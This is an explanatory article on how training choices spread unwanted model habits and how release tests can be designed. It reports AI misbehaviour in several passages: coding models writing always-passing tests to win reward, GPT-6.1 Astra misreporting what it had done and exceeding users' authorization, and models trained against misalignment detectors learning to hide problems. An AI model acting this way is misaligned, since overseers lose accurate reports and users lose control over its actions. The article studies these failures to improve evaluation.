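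With GPT-5.4, the creatures became common enough that OpenAI investigated where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

OpenAI then used its coding agent Codex to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers mentioning these creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the data sets in the audit. A reward that favored neither kind of answer would do so in about half of them. The report doesn't give the size of the difference in scores.

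The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, yet mentions of goblins also became more frequent without those instructions, by nearly the same relative amount. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior. It also describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the tic more common, some answers containing it become training examples for the next round, and the model learns to use it even more. A search of the examples that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The wider investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

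OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction OpenAI added for Codex that bans talk of creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

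One reward favored the goblins, so they aren't an example of behavior that no choice selected for. They are better evidence that a habit can spread far beyond the setting in which a metric rewarded it. The evidence for feedback through reused data is weaker, because OpenAI found goblins in that data but its report doesn't describe training a model without it for comparison. The rise in GPT-5.5 isn't conclusive either, because that model's training may still have included the faulty reward.

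### How far a trained habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) created a controlled version of the goblin case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained small open models to mention goblins in every answer, each under a single *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They then tested how often goblins appeared under other system prompts. They repeated this for three more habits, including sycophancy. With four habits, 15 system prompts and two starting models, they trained 120 models in all.

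Habits generally spread further when the training prompt left the model close to its default personality. Zhao and colleagues measured this closeness by comparing the model's internal activity under different prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under that prompt and 39 percent under others. After training under a "playful mentor" prompt, which resembles the Nerdy personality, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where goblins were 62 percentage points more common than elsewhere. OpenAI's goblins were also heavily concentrated in one personality, although some appeared outside it.

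The same experiments provide better evidence of interaction than either of OpenAI's cases. Zhao and colleagues trained some models first to mention goblins with no system prompt and then to be sycophantic under a particular prompt. Sycophancy was 20.7 points more common under its training prompt than under others in models that skipped the goblin stage, but only 7.4 points more common in models that went through it. Training a harmless habit first had made an unrelated and more serious one less specific to its training prompt, which a team that tested the goblin stage alone would have had no reason to expect.

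*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a related effect, in which training on documents links two behaviors of the same character. The link stays hidden until later training on one behavior brings out the other. Training stages can therefore interact, at least in experiments designed to look for interactions. It is still unknown how often this causes harm in commercial pipelines.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the spread. While training a model under one prompt, they penalized any change in its answers under the default prompt. In the goblin experiment, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 percent without reducing them under the training prompt. In a reinforcement-learning experiment on coding problems, models could earn the reward by writing a test that always passed. After ordinary training, they did so in 42 to 55 percent of answers, even when instructed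 not to. The penalty reduced this to 0.2 percent or less, and the models kept most of their accuracy gains. A team could use this penalty when training a personality, but it protects only against habits that spread to the default setting.

### Testing the full recipe and removing one change at a time

Return to the team with a 6 percent limit on flattery, and suppose it is considering two changes, A and B, with these invented results:

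| Version | Answers with flattery | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | Yes |
| A only | 5% | Yes |
| B only | 5% | Yes |
| A and B | 14% | No |

If the team tests one change at a time, it approves both. If the effects were additive, the two changes together would give 6 percent, still within the limit. The other 8 points come from the interaction, which the team can find only by testing the full recipe.

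The next step is to start with the full recipe and remove one change at a time. Removing a change means replacing the winning option with whatever the team would otherwise have used, such as the old data mixture or the default learning rate. With only two changes, this adds nothing new, because removing A leaves only B. With four changes, it shows which ones matter. If C and D have no effect on flattery, removing either one leaves the rate at 14 percent, while removing A or B lowers it to 5 percent.

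The sizes of these drops also help distinguish interaction from accumulation. Here they add up to 18 points (9 + 9 + 0 + 0), although the full recipe is only 10 points above the baseline. The sum is larger because removing either A or B eliminates the whole interaction, so its 8 points are counted twice. In the earlier example of accumulation, the full recipe is at 8 percent and each removal lowers it to 7, so the drops add up to 4 points, the same as the total rise.

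Testing the full recipe also makes accumulation easier to detect. With 1,000 answers from each version, the difference between 4 and 5 percent has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the team could easily mistake it for chance. The difference between 4 and 8 percent has a standard error of 1.1 points and is clearly visible. The team would need about 3,400 answers from each version to detect the one-point effect of a single change at two standard errors.

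Collecting more answers from each model doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, which can be large for traits like these. In the coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the rate of cheating after ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably between repeated runs. If flattery varied that much, the difference between two single runs could have a standard error of 11 points, and a drop from 14 to 5 percent would be weak evidence of a real change. A trait at 5 or 14 percent probably varies less than one near 50, but the team should still train at least the baseline and the full recipe more than once.

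#### Removal tests in practice

*Olmo 3* used a similar sequence to choose data for the phase after pretraining. It first tested each source by training on five billion tokens from it and five billion from the web, and comparing the result with a model trained on ten billion tokens of web text. Sources that did well went into a full mixture of 100 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* tested such mixtures in five major rounds, partly to see how the sources worked in combination, and briefly post-trained the resulting models to check that the gains lasted. These tests scored capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Since the models already exist, measuring flattery or answer length in them as well would take little extra work.

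Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the coding tool's system prompt in April 2026 that limited most final responses to 100 words, to make the tool less wordy. The line passed several weeks of internal testing, but in combination with other changes to the prompt it made the tool worse at coding. Anthropic found the cause by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. It withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

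The earlier tests had missed the drop, so the broader set of tests was as important as the removals. Testing the removal of a line from a prompt also requires no new training, so a team without the resources to run removal tests on its data may still be able to run them on its prompts.

### What the cheaper design misses

With four choices, testing every combination of old and new takes 2⁴, or 16, runs. Testing only the baseline, the full recipe, and the recipe with each choice removed in turn takes six. With ten choices, the two approaches take 1,024 and 12 runs.

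In a typical pipeline, the difference in compute is smaller than it looks from these numbers. Suppose the four choices are the mixture, the hyperparameters, the checkpoint and a short final training run. Both designs need every combination of old and new mixture with old and new hyperparameters, which takes four long training runs. The checkpoints come from those same runs. The full design needs only ten more short runs than the cheaper one, so it may well be worth the extra compute. If all four choices are changes to the pretraining data, however, every combination needs its own long run.

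The six-run design can fail to find the cause when a habit has more than one. Suppose any two of the changes A, B and C are enough to raise flattery to 14 percent. Each change passes on its own and the full recipe fails. Removing any one change still leaves at least two of the three in place, so those runs fail too, and the team has no lead on the cause.

Changes can also hide each other's effects. Suppose A and B together cause flattery, but C suppresses it, so the full recipe passes at 5 percent. Removing C reveals the problem, so the removal tests are worth running even when the full recipe passes. But if C and D each suppress the flattery, no single removal will reveal it, and it may appear only when a later team drops both. Anthropic encountered a hidden effect in the same investigation, where a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning was hard to reproduce partly because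 an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

For four choices, a compromise is to do eight runs: the baseline, the full recipe and each of the six pairs of changes. These runs are enough to identify the cause in both of these examples.

| Design for four choices | Runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and each change alone | 5 | All interactions, and the total of many small effects |
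| Baseline, full recipe and four removals | 6 | Causes that can stand in for each other, and effects that two changes both hide |
| Baseline, full recipe and six pairs | 8 | Which changes are responsible when an effect needs three of them |
| All combinations | 16 | Only effects too small or too rare to measure |

For longer lists of changes, software engineers have a search that needs fewer tests. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, starts with a program that stopped working after many changes and tests half of the changes at a time. If one half fails, the search continues there. If both halves pass, the cause must be a combination of changes from both, so the method searches each half while keeping the other applied. In an example with eight changes, which have 256 possible combinations, it finds the responsible pair in seven tests.

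The method is guaranteed to find a minimal cause only if adding changes to a failing set never repairs it and the failure has a single cause. A training pipeline can break both conditions, as the examples of hidden effects and interchangeable causes show. Zeller's tests also take minutes or hours and usually give a clear result, whereas a noisy measurement of flattery can send the search into the wrong half of the changes. The method suits long system prompts better than pretraining data.

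### Tracking traits that no metric rewards

All of these tests depend on measuring the right trait. A team can't list every habit in advance, but it can keep a fixed set of traits and measure them at each choice and in every generation of its models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a useful starting point, a prompt that asks a language model to read a training set and predict how it will change a model's behavior. The prompt mentions shifts in persona, style, vocabulary, framing, default formats, factual beliefs and refusals. From such categories, a team might choose to track:

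- how often the model agrees with a false statement by the user
- how often it praises the user or the question
- how often it refuses harmless requests
- the average length of its answers and how much formatting they use
- how often it expresses uncertainty
- how often it encourages the user to continue the conversation

At each choice, the team measures these traits in the winner and in a few randomly picked losers, on the same prompts. The difference estimates how much the choice shifted each trait. This comparison misses anything all the candidates learned in training. If a reward favors mentioning goblins in every run, the winner and the losers will mention them equally often. So the team also has to compare the winner with a fixed baseline, an older model whose behavior it knows well.

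The previous release is a poor baseline. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it returned to GG, a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. A team that compared HH only with GG would have underestimated the total change. If flattery starts at 4 percent and rises by one percentage point per release, each release looks only slightly worse than the one before it, but the third exceeds a 6 percent limit.

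A comparison over several generations only works if the prompts and the grading stay the same. If the team replaces the language model that grades the answers, the new one should also grade the baseline model's stored answers. Otherwise, a change in the grader will look like a change in the model.

Nobody would have put goblins on a list of traits to track. A team can catch verbal tics without a list by counting every word in a large sample of answers from two model generations and finding the words whose frequency rose most. The threshold must be strict, because testing 50,000 words at the usual 5 percent level would raise about 2,500 false alarms. If a word appears in 0.1 percent of answers and rises by 175 percent, the team needs about 11,000 answers from each model for a difference of three standard errors, and several times as many to meet a threshold strict enough for 50,000 words.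 A person then has to read some of the answers, because a flagged word may be used legitimately, as "frog" was.

The team should also break the results down by setting, such as personality, language or type of task. OpenAI could see that mentions of goblins had risen sharply across all of ChatGPT, but the breakdown by personality helped OpenAI find the reward behind the rise. The team should run the same counts on any model-written answers it plans to reuse as training data. If a tic is more common in the selected answers than in the model's answers overall, the selection favors it (*k* is above 1), and the team can filter those answers before training the next model on them.

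## Deciding whether to release the model

At release, a team can reject every candidate and keep the old model. If it tests on questions that no earlier choice has used, it can reject a model whose recorded gains were luck. In the running example, the recorded gains add up to 6.1 points, of which 2.0 are real. Suppose the team compares the final model with the one it started from on 1,000 fresh questions, and their scores differ on a fifth of them. The team releases the new model only if its gain is significantly above zero (a one-sided test at the 5 percent level). A model with no real gain would pass 5 percent of the time, and one with a real gain of 2.0 points would pass only 41 percent of the time, so the team would reject most models that had improved by that much. With 4,000 questions, a model with the 2.0-point gain would pass 88 percent of the time.

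New test questions won't reveal a trait that none of them measures, such as flattery in a test of accuracy. Rare behavior is hard to rule out even when a test covers it. A model that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts could still give them to up to 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). If it answers a million prompts a day, that is up to 3,000 harmful answers daily.

### Choosing on some folds and judging on another

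Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tests a rule for deciding whether an updated model should replace the current one. It needs only data the team already has:

1. Split the evaluation data into three equal parts, or folds.
2. On two of the folds, pick the candidate that beats the current model by the most. If none beats it, use the current model itself.
3. Record that pick's predictions on the third fold, which had no influence on the choice.
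4. Repeat until each fold has been the third one, then pool the recorded predictions.
5. Resample the pooled results at random 20,000 times, compute the gain over the current model each time, and find the value that 95 percent of these gains exceed.
6. Accept the update only if that value is above a fixed margin, which Sunaryono sets at half a point.
7. After accepting, choose again using all three folds, and deploy that winner.

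The final winner may differ from the candidates judged in step 3, so Sunaryono checked every deployed model on a separate holdout. Choosing and judging on the same data overstated the gain by 0.34 points on average across 11 data sets not used to design the rule. The estimate from separate folds was too low by the same amount.

Suppose a team applies the rule to 16 release candidates and 3,000 questions, and its picks differ from the current model on 10 percent of the questions. The gain then has a standard error of 0.58 points, so the measured gain must be at least 1.45 points for the lower bound to exceed 0.5 points.

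Sunaryono tested the rule on 76 real data sets or clinical tasks and 1,400 artificial ones, divided into five collections. When any gain on the evaluation data was enough to accept an update, 12.5 to 25.6 percent of the accepted updates were false improvements, depending on the collection, compared with at most 1.7 percent under BRIDGE. The table compares several rules on the 11 new data sets, with 100 decisions for each.

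| Rule | False improvements among accepted updates | Accepted per 100 decisions | Accepted with a true gain above half a point, per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any gain | 19.1% | 97 | 59.5 |
| Choose on half the data, judge on the other half | 3.2% | 17 | 16.2 |
| Choose on two thirds, judge on one third | 1.3% | 14 | 13.4 |
| Corrected t-test, choosing again in each split | 2.3% | 32 | 29.8 |
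| BRIDGE | 1.1% | 26 | 24.9 |

An ordinary holdout protects against false improvements about as well as BRIDGE, but it accepts fewer useful updates because it can use only part of the data to judge them. The corrected t-test accepts somewhat more of these updates than BRIDGE, with no statistically significant difference in false improvements between the two.

All the strict rules reject many good updates. BRIDGE accepted about a quarter as many updates as the rule that accepts any gain. Its accepted updates gained about 2.5 times as much on average, so its total gain was only about two thirds as large. A team that wants only the highest average score would do better to accept everything, as in the experiment with REUSE, where false improvements did little visible harm. Strictness makes more sense at release, where replacing a model has drawbacks of its own and can bring changes nobody measured.

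Most of the errors came from small gains. Of the updates that appeared to gain half a point or less, 38 to 64 percent were false improvements, compared with at most 4 percent of those that appeared to gain more than 2 points. On the 11 new data sets, the rule that accepts any gain had a false-improvement rate of 19.1 percent. Adding only the lower bound cut the rate to 7.0 percent, adding only the margin cut it to 10.2 percent, and adding only the separate folds cut it to 10.8 percent. A team without time to build the whole procedure could therefore start with the lower bound.

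The evidence is limited. *BRIDGE* is a single-author preprint, and nearly all of its data are tables rather than text or images. Sunaryono wrote down the analysis plans before the runs but did not register them with an outside body, and the main clinical result comes from a second run, which used a different metric after the first run failed the study's own criterion. In most tests, the candidates were 173 thresholds and weightings of the same few models, so their scores probably shared much of the same random error. Language models trained on different data could differ more, which would make separating the folds more important. BRIDGE also evaluates one update at a time, so a team that keeps proposing updates on the same questions still has the problem of adaptive reuse.

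### Evaluations kept unseen during development

Holding back questions from a familiar benchmark can show that a good score was partly luck, but a team needs a different benchmark for the same skill to find out whether a model has learned the skill or only the first benchmark's version of it. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this approach. The team developed post-training methods on one suite of benchmarks and kept a second suite unseen until the end. It then scored earlier versions of its models on both suites to check which of its decisions had carried over to the second.

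| Change | Development benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adding mathematics data, 8 billion parameters | MATH: 23.5 to 31.5 | DeepMind Mathematics: 23.3 to 32.3 |
| Adding "persona" data, 8 billion parameters | IFEval: 53.6 to 72.8 | IFEval-OOD: 18.0 to 17.6 |
| Later training stages, 8 billion parameters | MATH: 31.5 to 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 to 35.4 |
| Later training stages, 70 billion parameters | MATH: 53.7 to 63.0 | DeepMind Mathematics: 49.7 to 49.8 |

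The gain from the mathematics data carried over completely, but none of the gain in instruction following from the persona data did. IFEval tests whether models obey 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check. IFEval-OOD has the same structure but uses 52 other constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Testing on new IFEval prompts would probably have confirmed the 19-point gain, because the model had become better at obeying those 25 kinds of constraint.

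In *Tulu 3*, persona data raised the average score on five development benchmarks by 4.3 points, 3.8 of which came from IFEval, but raised the average on the five matching unseen benchmarks by only 0.5 points. *Tulu 3* nevertheless concludes that its choices generalized on average, which is fair for the pipeline as a whole because the later training stages raised both averages.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. *Tulu 3* attributes the gap mainly to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the models kept using it for DeepMind's questions, which don't require it. This often interfered with their reasoning and also made the program that extracts answers fail. A flaw in the unseen test may therefore explain some of the missing gain. Before rejecting a model for a poor unseen score, a team should read some of the failed answers.

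Benchmarks also don't stay unseen for long. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a new set of constraints, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of older ones. But IFBench came with a training set, which according to *LIFT* (2026) reuses the checking programs as rewards. A high IFBench score is weaker evidence of general instruction following if the model trained on that set.

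#### What the Olmo models showed

The institute continued the practice with its Olmo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the development benchmarks largely carried over to an unseen suite, and urges all developers to declare which benchmarks they held back. For *Olmo 3*, the institute held back four benchmarks until after release. In mathematics, the new 32-billion-parameter base model scored 8.0 points higher than its predecessor of the same size on the development benchmarks and 7.6 points higher on the unseen one. In code, it gained 19.2 points on the development benchmarks and 13.6 on the unseen one. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable, but gains this large on unseen tests are good evidence that most of the improvement was real.

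Comparisons with other developers' models are less reliable, because the Olmo team can vouch only that its own developers did not look at the unseen benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 54.7 on the development mathematics benchmarks, against 16.9 for Gaperon 8B, a model from another team. On the unseen mathematics benchmark, Gaperon scored 34.1 and Olmo 3 scored 23.7. Either the unseen benchmark tests rather different skills, or Gaperon's training had prepared it for such questions.

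The institute had already used three of the four benchmarks for *Tulu 3*, two in the unseen suite and one, the reasoning test BBH, in the development suite. People remember what worked last time, so some information about these tests could have reached Olmo 3 even if nobody ran them during its development. The effect is probably small, but a team that reuses its unseen suite for every generation of models will gradually turn it into a development suite.

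### Safety tests as a condition for release

Most safety tests used at release have a pass mark instead of a ranking. Suppose 20 percent of a team's candidates are bad, meaning they have some dangerous trait, and the test passes 95 percent of good candidates and 10 percent of bad ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 760 of the 800 good ones and 20 of the 200 bad ones pass. A passing model therefore has a 20/780, or 2.6 percent, chance of being bad.

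The probability that a passing candidate is bad doesn't depend on how many candidates the team tries, as long as each is fresh and independent. If the first four fail and the fifth passes, the fifth still has a 2.6 percent chance of being bad. Choosing the candidate with the highest score is different because of the winner's curse: the highest of many scores tends to overstate that candidate's quality.

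The probability that a passing model is bad rises if the team gives the same model several chances. Suppose the team tests each candidate up to five times, stopping at the first pass, and the results are independent. A bad model then has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, chance of passing, and almost every good model passes. The probability that a passing model is bad rises to 9.3 percent.

The team could also use the failures to steer training, perhaps by adding training examples for the prompts the model failed. If half of all bad models then pass, and the share of bad models hasn't changed, a passing model has an 11.6 percent chance of being bad.

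| How the team uses the test | Bad models that pass | Passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| One test for each fresh candidate | 10% | 2.6% |
| Up to five tests for each candidate | 41% | 9.3% |
| Failures steer training until half of bad models pass | 50% | 11.6% |
| Failures steer training until all bad models pass | 100% | 20.8% |

In the last row, passing the test is no longer a reason to trust the model. The figure is slightly above the original 20 percent because the test still rejects a few good models.

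Repeating a test can also make it stricter. If every candidate must pass two independent tests of this quality, the probability that a passing model is bad falls to 0.3 percent, though about 10 percent of good models then fail. Two tests that miss the same bad models would help much less.

#### Testing against training on the same test

Matt MacDermott made the general argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), a post about tests for AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If developers add a penalty for failing such a test to the training objective, training may produce models that hide the problem. If they instead run the test only after training and discard every model that fails, Bayes' rule applies as in the example above. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works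 well, but it stops working if you advertise the sentence and a large prize on a poster, because anyone can look up the translation.

MacDermott concedes that real developers fall between these two cases, because they use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. The approach also depends on having enough good candidates and a good test. If 1 percent of candidates are good and good ones are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a passing model has only about a 2 percent chance of being good.

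Critics of the post accept the arithmetic but dispute the conclusion that training against such a test is always a mistake. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of good to bad after passing = odds before × (share of good models that pass / share of bad models that pass)

Training on the test usually makes the second factor worse, but it can improve the first. In the example where half of bad models pass, training on the test would still reduce the share of passing models that are bad if it cut the share of bad candidates from 20 percent to below about 4.8 percent. This could happen if the safety examples teach the model to behave well in general, rather than only on the test. A team can't tell whether this has happened from the test it trained on, so it needs another test that it kept out of training.

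The reply also challenges the assumption that candidates are independent, which matters more for a real release. Candidates from one team usually share a base model, most of their data and the ideas of the same people. Suppose the team thinks its pipeline is equally likely to produce bad models 5 percent or 35 percent of the time. The average is still 20 percent, so a first candidate that passes still has a 2.6 percent chance of being bad. But three failures in a row would make the 35 percent rate far more likely. If the fourth candidate then passes, its chance of being bad is 5.2 percent, twice as high.

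For this reason, the reply recommends using failures to identify and drop bad training ideas, instead of drawing new candidates until one passes. That seems right when full training runs are expensive, but it makes the test part of development. A practical compromise is two sets of safety tests, one that developers can learn from and one used only to decide releases.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

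In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

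The model had also become less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to Jain's statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two changes may be connected, since a model trained to persist might also be more willing to work around a restriction, but OpenAI has not said so publicly. No launch test had tracked flattery in the GPT-4o update, but this time OpenAI measured the traits that had become worse and gave those results more weight than the gains.

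The press reports give no failure rates or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how strict the decision was or how many bad models the same tests would let through.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. That is a sensible use of an expensive model, but the next candidate will be built from one that failed safety tests. If those failures guide its training, passing the same tests will be weaker evidence than it would have been for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI would need tests of honesty and authorization that did not influence the new training.

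### A release checklist

Before anyone sees a release result, the team should settle the first four points.

1. Write down the pass mark for each test, the number of times a model may take it, and who can block the release.
2. Check that no earlier choice used the release questions, and that there are enough of them for a model with the expected real gain to pass.
3. Set the smallest gain worth a release, and require the lower bound of the measured gain to exceed it.
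4. For each important skill, include an unseen benchmark from a different source than the development benchmarks.
5. Test the complete model, with its final system prompt and tools, and compare its unmeasured traits with those of a fixed older model.
6. Count every candidate that failed before this one. After several failures, look for a shared cause before testing another.
7. Retire any safety test whose failures guided training, and replace it with one the developers haven't seen.
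8. Read a sample of answers, including some that passed, and give the readers the power to delay the release.
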